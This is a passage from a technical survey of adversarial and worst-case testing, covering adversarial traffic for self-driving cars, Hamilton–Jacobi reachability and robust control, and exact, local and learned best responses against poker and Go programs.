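Recent work uses adversarial traffic to train cars as well as to test them. *PCASim* (2026) lets a user describe a dangerous situation in words. A language model turns the description into a traffic scenario using a library of earlier scenarios, and reinforcement learning then controls both the victim and the hostile cars. The system adds the best new scenarios to the library and uses them to train driving policies. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) searches for dangerous starting arrangements of traffic instead of dangerous behaviour by other drivers, much as Uesato and colleagues did with race tracks.

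*Closed-loop adversarial training*, which *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) summarizes, combines learning to drive and generating hostile traffic in a single process. The victim keeps changing, so attacks that worked in the last round may fail only because they were found against an earlier version of the driver. A falling crash rate during such training is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. To measure the worst case, a tester has to freeze the finished driver and train a new adversary against it.

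The Michigan group behind dense reinforcement learning has also worked on training self-driving cars. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu, who leads the group, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training a car to handle one kind of danger often makes another appear. To address this, the group trains on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulation, and they include a manoeuvre that worked. The university reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at Mcity, but doesn't specify the measure or say whether the researchers trained a new adversary against the improved car.

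## Worst-case disturbances in continuous control

Many of the adversaries in the driving tests chose from a short list of moves. For forces that vary continuously, such as wind, friction and motor torque, control engineers use calculus to find the worst disturbance. The slope of the value function gives the direction to push, and for many machines a one-line formula gives the worst push. Engineers use this formula mostly to design controllers that withstand disturbances, but an adversary can also use it against a fixed victim.

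### From the Bellman equation to a differential equation

Suppose that the state x changes at the rate f(x, u, d), where u is the controller's action and d is the disturbance. The controller earns reward at the rate r(x, u), and a delay of Δt multiplies later rewards by e^(−ρΔt). If the controller follows a fixed policy π, let V(x) be the reward it still earns from state x under the worst disturbance. Over a very short time Δt, the Bellman equation is

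V(x) = min over d of [ r(x, π(x)) Δt + e^(−ρΔt) V(x + f(x, π(x), d) Δt) ]

For small Δt, e^(−ρΔt) is about 1 − ρΔt, and V(x + f Δt) is about V(x) + ∇V(x) · f Δt. Here ∇V is the gradient, the list of V's slopes in each state variable. Substituting both, cancelling V(x) and dividing by Δt leaves the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*:

ρV(x) = min over d of [ r(x, π(x)) + ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x), d) ]

The same name covers the version in which a controller maximizes over u and there is no adversary. If the controller and the disturbance both optimize, the result is the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation*:

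ρV(x) = max over u, min over d of [ r(x, u) + ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d) ]

The Bellman version gives the best response to one particular victim, whereas the Isaacs version may miss a weakness specific to that victim because it gives the disturbance that is worst for the best possible controller.

Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second toward a wall. Its brakes can slow it by up to 5 metres per second squared, and the disturbance can reduce that deceleration by 1 metre per second squared. Against the full disturbance, the best controller needs 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop, while a victim that never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared needs 10² / (2 × 3) = 16.7 metres. If the victim starts braking between 12.5 and 16.7 metres from the wall, its position is safe according to the Isaacs equation, but an adversary built for this victim can make it crash.

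### Which way to push

Many vehicles and robots have dynamics that are linear in their inputs, though not in their state:

f(x, u, d) = a(x) + B(x)u + C(x)d

If the reward does not depend on d, the disturbance then appears in only one term, z · d, where z = C(x)ᵀ∇V(x). Each entry of z is the rate at which one component of the disturbance raises V. The worst disturbance depends on how the problem limits d:

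- If its total length is at most α, then d* = −α z / |z|. A dot product with a vector of limited length is smallest when the vector points the opposite way at full length.
- If each component d_j lies between −D_j and D_j, then d_j* = −D_j sign(z_j). Each component contributes separately, so each goes to whichever limit lowers V.

For example, let z = (3, −4). If the disturbance can have a length of at most 0.5, the worst one is (−0.3, 0.4), which lowers V at a rate of 2.5. If each component is instead limited separately to a magnitude of 0.5, the worst disturbance is (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers V at a rate of 3.5. Engineers call a policy that always jumps between limits *bang-bang* control.

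With this formula, the adversary doesn't have to search through every combination of disturbances. Twenty disturbances with two limits each have about a million combinations of extremes, but the adversary only has to compute 20 signs. To do so, it needs C(x) and an accurate gradient. If a slope has the wrong sign, the adversary applies that disturbance at full strength in the wrong direction.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing the gradient. The method simulates one step with each input at its upper limit and one at its lower limit, then compares the values of the two next states. That takes 40 evaluations for 20 disturbances and requires only a simulator that can start in any state.

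### Robust fitted value iteration

*Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) combined these formulas with fitted value iteration. The resulting method, *robust fitted value iteration* (rFVI), trains a controller against four adversaries at once. They disturb the state, the controller's action, its sensor readings and the machine's physical parameters, such as masses. The first three disturbances are limited in total length, and each parameter may be off by up to 15%. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in full.

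The value network has the form

V(x) = −(x − x_goal)ᵀ L(x) L(x)ᵀ (x − x_goal)

where L(x) is a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal, averaged over several neural networks. This makes V zero at the goal and negative everywhere else, and its gradient at the goal is zero, so the controller does nothing there. Angles enter as sines and cosines, which avoids a jump where a full turn ends.

The training loop has four steps:

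1. Draw states uniformly from the whole state space.
2. At each state, compute ∇V and use it to find both sides' actions. The disturbance follows the formulas above. The controller balances the gain from acting against the cost of the action. With a cost of ½Ru² for a single input, for example, its action is Bᵀ∇V / R.
3. Simulate the known equations of motion for a while, recomputing both sides' actions along the way. Add the discounted reward to the network's value for the final state, and average over several simulation lengths.
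4. Fit the network to these totals and return to step 2.

The program also randomly varies the strength of some disturbances so the controller does not overfit to one worst case. The formulas for sensor and parameter errors are approximate because they ignore the errors' effect on B.

Lutter and colleagues tested the method on swinging up and balancing a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a *Furuta pendulum*, which hangs from a rotating arm. They compared it with cFVI, the same method without an adversary, and with three deep reinforcement learning methods: SAC (soft actor-critic), PPO, and DDPG (an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy). For these three, the table shows the versions trained with random starting pendulum angles and randomized machine parameters. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are success rates.

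| Method | Simulated pendulum | Simulated cart-pole | Simulated Furuta | Physical cart-pole | Physical Furuta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFVI | −32.7 | −27.1 | −41.3 | −74.1 (100%) | −278.0 (100%) |
| cFVI | −30.5 | −24.2 | −27.7 | −143.7 (73%) | −82.1 (100%) |
| SAC | −31.4 | −24.2 | −28.1 | −296.4 (40%) | −92.3 (100%) |
| DDPG | −32.5 | −27.2 | −32.1 | −318.1 (0%) | −156.7 (100%) |
| PPO | −35.6 | −44.8 | −48.5 | −143.8 (40%) | −80.6 (100%) |

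All five methods succeeded every time in simulation. The adversary lowered rFVI's reward there, because rFVI trains for the worst case, which the test did not include. On the physical cart-pole, rFVI did best by a wide margin. Its strong corrections overcame the friction that holds the cart in place, whereas the cFVI cart drifted back and forth. Another version of SAC also succeeded every time, but with a reward of only −394.8. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per method. If so, the gap between rFVI and PPO is clear, but the gap between rFVI and cFVI would arise by chance about one time in ten.

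On the physical Furuta pendulum, rFVI did much worse than all four alternatives. Its controller was close to bang-bang, and small delays in the control loop made it chatter while balancing, which caused large action costs. It did better when the experimenters attached weights to the pendulum. The rFVI controller followed nearly the same path with every weight, while cFVI needed several attempts once the added weight reached 3 grams, and the deep reinforcement learning controllers began to fail.

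An added weight stays constant during a run, so these tests measure robustness to a wrong model, not to an adversary that reacts. rFVI also had one advantage in the comparison, because it used the exact equations of its simulator while the deep reinforcement learning methods learned from rollouts.

A variant that trained only on states the controller had visited failed on both the cart-pole and the Furuta pendulum. The adversary blocked every early attempt, so the controller learned to do nothing and avoid the penalty for acting. Sampling the whole state space prevents this, but Lutter and colleagues acknowledge that it is infeasible in high dimensions.

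### Reachable and reach-avoid sets

For safety, what matters is often only whether the adversary can force a failure. Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to the failure set, with negative values inside the set. The value V(x, t) is now the smallest l between time t and the deadline T when the controller maximizes this minimum and the disturbance minimizes it. States with V ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*, from which the disturbance can force a failure by T. A *reach-avoid set* contains the states from which the controller can reach a goal without failing first, whatever the disturbance does.

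In discrete time, the solver works backward with

V(x, k) = min( l(x), max over u, min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) )

where f gives the next state. The outer minimum records failures permanently. A vehicle that hits a wall and bounces clear still counts as having crashed. In continuous time, this becomes

min( ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d), l(x) − V ) = 0

with V = l at the deadline.

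Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, illustrate this with two vehicles of equal speed, a pursuer that wants a collision and an evader that does not. Three variables describe the evader's view of the pursuer: relative position (x₁, x₂) and relative heading x₃. The pursuer's turn rate affects only x₃ directly, so the pursuer turns as fast as it can in whichever direction lowers V. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are V's slopes and ω is the maximum turn rate, this contributes −ω|p₃| to the equation, and the evader's best turn contributes +ω|p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃|. (The paper prints these signs the other way round, which would suit an evader that wants to collide.)

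Grid solvers for this equation can handle only a few state variables. Bansal and Tomlin put the limit at five, or seven with a grid so coarse that errors build up fast. The practical limit has hardly changed since. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes grid methods as accurate for systems with typically fewer than six variables. Larger problems are feasible only if they split into independent parts.

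### Radial basis functions and conservative Q-learning

Instead of using a grid, one can represent V as a weighted sum of smooth bumps called *radial basis functions*. In *Approximate dynamic programming for stochastic reachability*, Kariotoglou, Summers and colleagues used 100 Gaussian bumps to estimate the probability that a controller reaches a target without leaving a safe region. The disturbance was random noise, not an adversary. They looked for the smallest function that satisfies the upper-bound inequality from the Bellman equation, but enforced the inequality only at randomly sampled states and actions.

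With two state variables and two controls, a grid solution took 748 minutes. The approximation took 9.22 minutes with 200,000 samples and had an error of 2.3%; with 10,000 samples, it took 27 seconds and had an error of 8.3%. With three state variables and three controls, the grid was too large to store, but the approximation took about 10 minutes. Its predicted success rates differed from simulated ones by about 17% on average and were too low in 90% of starting states.

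The predicted upper bound was lower than the success rate the controller actually achieved, so the sampling had made the bound invalid. Low predictions are reassuring for someone who wants the controller to succeed, but if the target were a crash and an adversary were choosing the actions, the same error would understate the risk.

Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, include an adversary and remove the deadline. Let g(x) be positive at the goal and c(x) positive where the system is safe. Their Bellman equation is

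V(x) = min( c(x), max( g(x), γ max over u, min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ) )

and V is positive exactly where the controller can win. With γ below 1, value iteration converges. Discounting usually distorts a reachability value, but here it only shrinks V toward zero and leaves its sign unchanged. The sign can still be hard to read in practice. With γ = 0.99, a goal 1,000 steps away contributes only 0.004% of its original value.

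To avoid overestimating the winning region, Li and colleagues use *conservative Q-learning*, which subtracts a penalty λ at every update. If the fit were exact, the learned value would be between λ and λ/(1 − γ) below the true one. For λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the gap is between 0.05 and 5, so the learned value can be far too low.

The experiment used three carts with six state variables in total. One cart had to reach a goal while staying clear of the others, and the adversary could push that cart half as hard as the controller could. With an exact solution, the controller would have won every run that started in the winning region. From 1,000 starting states in each learned region, it won 85.4% of runs with no penalty, 88.4% with λ = 0.01 and 91.3% with λ = 0.05, the largest penalty, which also shrank the region by 17.5%.

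### Neural solvers and jointly trained opponents

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network V_θ(x, t). It draws random states and times and trains the network to make the left-hand side of the reachability equation zero, so it needs no examples of correct values. Training begins at the deadline, where V is known, and gradually extends to earlier times. The network uses sine functions instead of the usual piecewise linear units, because both the equation and the worst disturbance depend on V's slopes. Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated it on a collision problem with nine state variables and a narrow road passage problem with ten.

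*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) instead learns from simulated runs, using an actor-critic method to train a controller, a disturbance policy and a critic together. Feng, Sahin and colleagues argue that the training target keeps shifting because each of the three changes in response to the others, and that errors can build up over long runs. *MAGICS* (2024) is a successor designed to converge. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), it reaches a *local minimax* solution, which does not rule out a stronger disturbance of a very different kind. That paper applies MAGICS to a two-player robot game with 62 observed quantities and 12 action variables.

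The largest published state dimensions come from systems that split into simple parts. Feng, Sahin and colleagues report results with 80 state variables on such a system. Its structure let them check the answer exactly, but it appears to have no adversary. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results with 40 variables on the same kind of system, also without a disturbance. Recent tests on a quadrotor drone, whose motions do not separate so easily, use 13 variables. Feng, Sahin and colleagues also trained a safety system for a small racing car from images of 128 × 128 pixels, or over 16,000 inputs, although the car's own motion has far fewer variables. In 50 simulated trials on unfamiliar tracks with moderate disturbances, the system prevented all collisions, compared with a 48% collision rate without it.

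### States wrongly called safe

A small error in V matters most near zero. If a state's true value is −0.01 and the network's estimate is 0.02 too high, the network labels an unsafe state safe. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to DeepReach's training objective. V can only fall as the time remaining grows, because the adversary has longer to act. If the network's V falls too slowly, it ends up too high. DeepReach penalizes falling too slowly and too quickly equally, so it can overestimate safety as often as it underestimates it.

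ConDR trains V to fall faster than the equation requires, by a margin ε. An exact solution of this altered problem would lie below the true value by at most ε times the remaining time, so it would never classify an unsafe state as safe. Further terms stop the network from classifying every state as unsafe. In tests with up to 13 variables, ConDR misclassified fewer unsafe states than DeepReach and a later variant, and its controllers had fewer collisions.

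A trained network does not solve the problem exactly, so it still needs a check. Suppose its value V_θ falls too slowly by at most δ per second at any state, over a horizon of T seconds. Then V_θ overestimates the true value by at most δT, and every state with V_θ > δT is safe against all permitted disturbances. This restores the worst-case guarantee, but a single region with a large error raises δ and shrinks the certified safe set everywhere. The guarantee also requires an error bound that holds at every state. Random samples can only estimate that bound, so in practice the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

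Another check runs the controller from random states that the network calls safe, and raises the threshold for "safe" until failures are rare enough. Feng, Sahin and colleagues require a failure rate of at most 1% with a confidence of 1 − 10^−10. If no run fails, about 2,300 runs are enough. They compared three methods on a drone flying through a gate, where most random starting states were doomed:

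| Method | States called safe | Runs that succeeded | Unsafe states called safe | States verified as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC (DeepReach with extra training on simulated runs) | 2.06% | 0.63% | 1.95% | 0% |
| ISAACS | 67.67% | 0% | 67.67% | 0% |
| New method | 3.73% | 4.82% | 0.14% | 3.65% |

The 1.95% for DeepReachMPC is low only because nearly all the states were unsafe. The published rates imply that about 94% of the states it classified as safe ended in failure, compared with about 3.5% for the new method. These runs test each method's value function together with its own controller, so a better controller might have avoided failure from some of the states counted as errors.

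In a problem with no adversary, a successful run proves that its starting state is safe, at least in the simulator. Lee, Lee and colleagues use this fact in training by taking the lower of the network's estimate and the result of a simulated run. With an adversary, a successful run may mean only that the disturbance was weak, so a verified failure rate of 1% applies only to the disturbance policy used in the test runs.

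## Exact, heuristic and learned best responses in poker

Testers of cars and drones rarely know the worst case, so they usually cannot measure how far an approximate adversary falls short of it. Poker allows this comparison in one popular two-player version, where a computer can find the strongest possible adversary exactly. A computer cannot do this in another two-player version, but researchers have attacked strong programs in both.

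Both versions are forms of Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. Calling when there is no bet to match is a check. One player starts each hand with a forced bet, the *big blind*, and the other puts in half as much. *Limit* hold'em fixes the size of every bet, while *no-limit* hold'em lets players bet any number of their remaining chips. Researchers measure winnings per hand in *milliblinds*, or thousandths of a big blind. Professionals aim to win at least 50 per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750.

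### Best responses and exploitability

A *best response* to a victim's policy is the policy that wins the most against it on average. The players swap seats after every hand, so the *exploitability* of a policy π averages over the two seats:

ε(π) = ½ [ best response's winnings from seat 1 + best response's winnings from seat 2 ]

One player's gain is the other's loss, so a policy that no opponent can beat on average over both seats has an exploitability of zero. Two such policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player gains by changing policy. Some papers report *NashConv*, the sum of the two terms, which is twice the exploitability.

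A policy can be highly exploitable even if its results against ordinary opponents don't show it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium policy, which chooses at random, but loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper.

Because the adversary cannot see the victim's cards, it must act the same way in all the states it cannot tell apart, which together form an *information set*. Ordinary dynamic programming over the true states would let the adversary use the victim's cards and overstate the exploitability. The adversary must instead weight each pair of cards the victim might hold by the probability that the victim holds it and would have bet as it did. The victim's policy is fixed, so Bayes' rule gives these probabilities exactly.

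### A best response in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker has three cards: jack, queen and king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player can check or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player can also check, which ends the hand, or bet. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

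Suppose the victim chooses every action with probability ½, whatever its card. An adversary in the first seat can expect the following winnings, assuming that it responds as well as possible if it checks and the victim bets:

| Adversary's card | Bet | Check |
|---|---|---|
| King | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Queen | 0.5 | 0 |
| Jack | −0.5 | −1 |

With a queen, for example, a bet wins one chip when the victim folds. When the victim calls, the adversary is equally likely to win or lose two chips, so the bet wins ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 chips on average. The best response bets with a queen or jack and can bet or check with a king. It wins (1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 = 1/2 chip per hand. The same calculation for the second seat gives 5/12. The victim's exploitability is the average of the two, 11/24 or 0.4583, the figure that *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of hidden-information games for training programs, gives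 for random play.

This victim's bets contain no information about its card. Suppose instead that a victim in the first seat always bets with a king, never bets with a queen, and bets with a jack a fraction b of the time. If it bets and the adversary holds a queen, the victim has a jack with probability b / (1 + b). Folding loses one chip, while calling earns

2 × b / (1 + b) − 2 × 1 / (1 + b) = −2(1 − b) / (1 + b)

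Calling is better than folding only if b is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the adversary loses one chip on average either way. An adversary that could see the victim's card would call against a jack and fold against a king, losing only 0.25 chips on average.

### An exact adversary for limit hold'em

Two-player limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states. Visiting every state once would take ten years at three billion states per second, and researchers had thought computing an exact best response was infeasible. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) showed how to compute one in about a day.

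The standard method is backward induction over information sets. It tracks how likely the victim is to reach each point with each pair of cards, and uses these probabilities to compute the adversary's average winnings at the end of the hand. Johanson and colleagues made four changes:

1. They followed the *public* course of the hand, meaning the bets and public cards that both players can see. At each point, the program handles all of the adversary's possible cards together, up to 1,326 pairs, so it needs to look up the victim's policy only once instead of once per pair. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
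2. They sorted the possible pairs by strength at the end of each hand. Moving up the sorted list, the program keeps running totals of the probability that the victim's cards are weaker, equal or stronger, and corrects them for cards that both players cannot hold at once. This was 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair with every other.
3. They merged situations that differ only in the names of the suits, which made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the victim also treats the suits alike.
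4. They split the rest into 24,570 independent problems of about 4.5 minutes each. The total was 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

None of these steps approximates anything. The method does need the victim's complete policy, however, so it cannot be used on a black box.

Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table compares it with each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, in milliblinds per hand:

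| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (IRO version) | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (TBR version) | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, although it played them almost evenly. PULPO was among the most exploitable, yet it won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings. Even the least exploitable program could lose 135 milliblinds per hand, over 2.5 times what a professional aims to win. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent who did not know the program's policy in advance would be unlikely to win that much.

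Most of these programs used *card abstraction*. Their designers grouped similar cards, solved the resulting smaller game, and had the program play all the cards in a group the same way. Johanson and colleagues found that finer groups consistently made programs less exploitable in limit hold'em, although earlier research on a toy game had found that finer groups could make them more exploitable. They also found a form of overfitting. As the solving algorithm ran longer, exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, but exploitability in the real game fell at first and then slowly rose. An adversary that used the same card groups as the victim would have missed that rise. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) likewise evaluates card groupings by computing an exact best response in the original game.

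### Local best response

No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^14 for limit, so computing an exact best response is infeasible. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) proposed a substitute that needs little computation, called *local best response* (LBR). It computes the probabilities of the victim's cards exactly, but makes a simple assumption about how the rest of the hand will be played.

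LBR starts by treating all of the victim's possible pairs of cards as equally likely. After each action by the victim, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the victim would have taken that action with those cards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. To choose its own action, it assumes that the victim may fold immediately, but that otherwise nobody will bet again.

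Let P be the pot, c the chips needed to call, and w the probability that LBR has the better cards at the end. Folding is worth 0, and calling is worth

wP − (1 − w)c

For a bet of a, let f be the probability that the victim folds and w′ the probability that LBR beats the cards with which the victim would stay in. The bet is worth

fP + (1 − f) [ w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a) ]

Suppose the pot is 100 chips, there is no bet to call, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 40 chips. If a bet of 100 makes the victim fold 60% of the time, and LBR wins 25% of the hands where the victim calls, the bet is worth 60 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100) = 50 chips. LBR therefore bets, even though it will probably lose if the victim calls.

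LBR then plays many hands against the victim. It follows the rules and never sees the victim's cards, so its average winnings are a lower bound on those of a best response, apart from sampling error. However, it needs the victim's action probabilities for every possible pair of cards, not just the pair the victim holds.

LBR can be tested against a victim that always calls, because the best response to that victim is known. The best response waits for all the public cards and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It does this in half of the hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, so with 200 big blinds per player it earns ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in every round, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%. It won 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the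 first two rounds.

### The effect of the permitted bets

Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against several competition programs, and Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (*DeepStack*, 2017) later ran it against their own program of the same name. The table shows LBR's winnings in milliblinds per hand. LBR could always fold or call in the listed rounds. Where the table lists only some rounds, LBR did not bet in the others. The 56 bet sizes range from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus a bet of all LBR's chips ("all-in").

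| Bets LBR could make | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 | −428 |
| Pot-sized or all-in, rounds 3–4 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 | −383 |
| 56 sizes, rounds 3–4 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 | −775 |
| 56 sizes, round 2 | 983 | 1,227 | 847 | 1,008 | −602 |
| 56 sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 | – |

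Hyperborean, Slumbot and Act1 all use card abstraction, and each lost more than 3 big blinds per hand in at least one setting. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where the differences between the top three were less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

Giving LBR more options sometimes made it much worse. It won 4,675 milliblinds per hand from Hyperborean when it could bet only in the last two rounds, but 574 when it could bet in all four. A true best response could ignore the extra options, so the drop is due to LBR's short-sightedness. It bets before it has learned much about the victim's cards, or makes the victim fold before the pot has grown. Each setting still gives a valid lower bound, so the tester can use the highest.

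Pot-sized and all-in bets were enough to cause most of the losses, and the victims' simplified games almost always included these bets. The losses therefore came mainly from grouping cards rather than from unfamiliar bet sizes.

Full Cards, by contrast, does not group cards, but it was designed for a game whose only bets are pot-sized and all-in, so it has to treat any other bet as one of those. LBR won 2,403 milliblinds per hand against it with unfamiliar bet sizes but lost 536 without them. Lisý and Bowling could also compute an exact best response for the game restricted to pot-sized and all-in bets. It won 90 milliblinds per hand, 626 more than LBR, so Full Cards was exploitable in that game even though LBR lost to it.

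*The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar problem when LBR was tested against a neural network that had learned no-limit hold'em with the same two bet sizes. LBR lost 519 chips per hand when it could use both sizes, about as many as a player acting at random. It lost 867 when it could use them only in the last two rounds, but won 46 when it could only fold or call. Testing only the versions with more options would have revealed no weakness in the network.

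### The DeepStack result

DeepStack computes its policy as it plays instead of storing a complete one. Before each action, it solves the next part of the hand from the actual cards and bets, using a neural network to estimate the value of what comes after. It therefore doesn't have to play groups of cards alike or convert unfamiliar bets into familiar ones. Its action probabilities in a given situation do not change from one hand to the next, so it still counts as a fixed victim.

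LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings, by between 383 and 775 milliblinds per hand, with margins of error of up to 255. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports that LBR also lost when the experimenters changed the bets that DeepStack considers in its search. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than the earlier programs, or finding its weaknesses requires an adversary that looks further ahead.

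The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. LBR's losses give no useful lower bound on exploitability, which is never negative. The Full Cards result shows that LBR can lose by hundreds of milliblinds to a victim that a best response would beat. But LBR is good at finding errors caused by card groups and unfamiliar bets, and it found one or the other in every other program in the table. Its failure to beat DeepStack is therefore good evidence that DeepStack lacks large errors of these kinds.

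DeepStack also beat 33 professional players by an average of 486 milliblinds per hand, after a correction for luck. Eleven played at least 3,000 hands, and the most successful of these lost an estimated 70 ± 119 milliblinds per hand. Unlike LBR, the players could plan several actions ahead, but they could not see DeepStack's action probabilities and had only a few thousand hands to find a weakness.

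### Training a best response

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced LBR's assumption about future bets with a trained neural network. To choose an action, their adversary:

1. draws a possible set of hidden cards for the victim, using the same exact probabilities as LBR
2. simulates the rest of the game with Monte Carlo tree search, taking the victim's moves from its actual policy and using the network to estimate the value of positions where the search stops
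3. repeats this, 800 times in the card and dice games, and favors the actions that the search tried most often.

The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the final result, which improves the next search. Its input excludes the victim's hidden cards, so it learns values averaged over them.

The table shows how much of the exact value this adversary achieved. Leduc poker is a two-round game with six cards, and Liar's Dice is a bluffing game with one die per player. The "trained" victims learned with an actor-critic method. All values are NashConv, which sums over both seats. The hold'em figures are in big blinds.

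| Game | Victim | Learned adversary | LBR | Exact value | Learned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.47 | – | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained | 1.53 | – | 1.58 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.07 | – | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained | 4.46 | – | 4.78 | 93% |
| Hold'em | Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Hold'em | Always calls | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 | 69% |
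| Hold'em | Random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 | 99% |

LBR did better than the learned adversary against the victim that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is exactly right for that victim. The learned adversary won much more than LBR against random play, where planning several steps ahead helps.

The paper's text describes the hold'em test as no-limit, but a table caption labels it limit. The caption must be right, because 2.33 big blinds is twice the 1,163 milliblinds that Johanson and colleagues calculated for always calling in limit hold'em. In no-limit, that policy loses about 50 big blinds per hand. The poker results therefore concern only very weak victims in limit hold'em, which already had an exact solution method, and do not establish how exploitable DeepStack is.

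Timbers and colleagues also show that a strong player can be poor at exploiting a particular opponent. Against the trained Leduc victim, a near-equilibrium program won only 30% of what a best response would have won. Equilibrium play protects a player against every opponent, but it isn't tailored to any one opponent's mistakes.

Learning is a poor choice when exact calculation is feasible. In Leduc poker, the exact best response took 30 microseconds to compute and the learned one took 150 seconds, five million times as long.

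### Chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues then trained adversaries against their own versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. These games have no hidden information, so the adversary does not need to infer the victim's cards as it would in poker. Exploitability is also less informative here, because a strong deterministic player that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest using the amount of training needed to beat a victim as a further measure of its strength.

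In chess, the adversary learned to beat a version of the victim that had trained on 50,000 batches of positions, but not versions that had trained on 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary never won a game against these versions, so it had no wins to start learning from. Adversaries in driving tests face the same problem when crashes are too rare. The victim was not especially strong, and even with search it could beat the chess program Stockfish only up to level 5. The failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that the victim was robust.

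The Go victim was stronger. Even without search, its network won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The adversary still learned to beat it reliably, although learning took longer when the victim searched more before each move. It won by exploiting the scoring. Human players remove stones that are clearly lost before they count the score, but most Go software does not. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full, and the victim passed because it wrongly expected to win. Human players would have counted the final position as a win for the victim.

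The result is a valid lower bound under the software's rules, but it does not show that the victim misjudges ordinary Go positions. Later attacks on KataGo, a much stronger Go program, raised the same question about scoring. The experiment also required a lot of computation, using 68 of Google's specialized machine learning chips for a day.

### Recent work on hidden-information games

Exact calculations now cover much larger games than Leduc poker, which has only 936 information sets. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released software that computes exact exploitability in 30 to 90 seconds for five games with millions of information sets. One of these, a version of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves, has about 20 billion states and 6 million information sets. The software uses a representation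 roughly 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. Such games would be a harder test for learned adversaries than the ones Timbers and colleagues used, and the results could still be compared with the exact answer.

For games that remain too large, *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) addresses a weakness similar to LBR's. Earlier search methods that adapt to a known opponent assumed it would play rationally beyond the point where the search stopped, so they could not exploit its later mistakes. The new method uses information about the opponent beyond that point too. In poker and a battleship game, it more than doubled the winnings against opponents who made their mistakes there.

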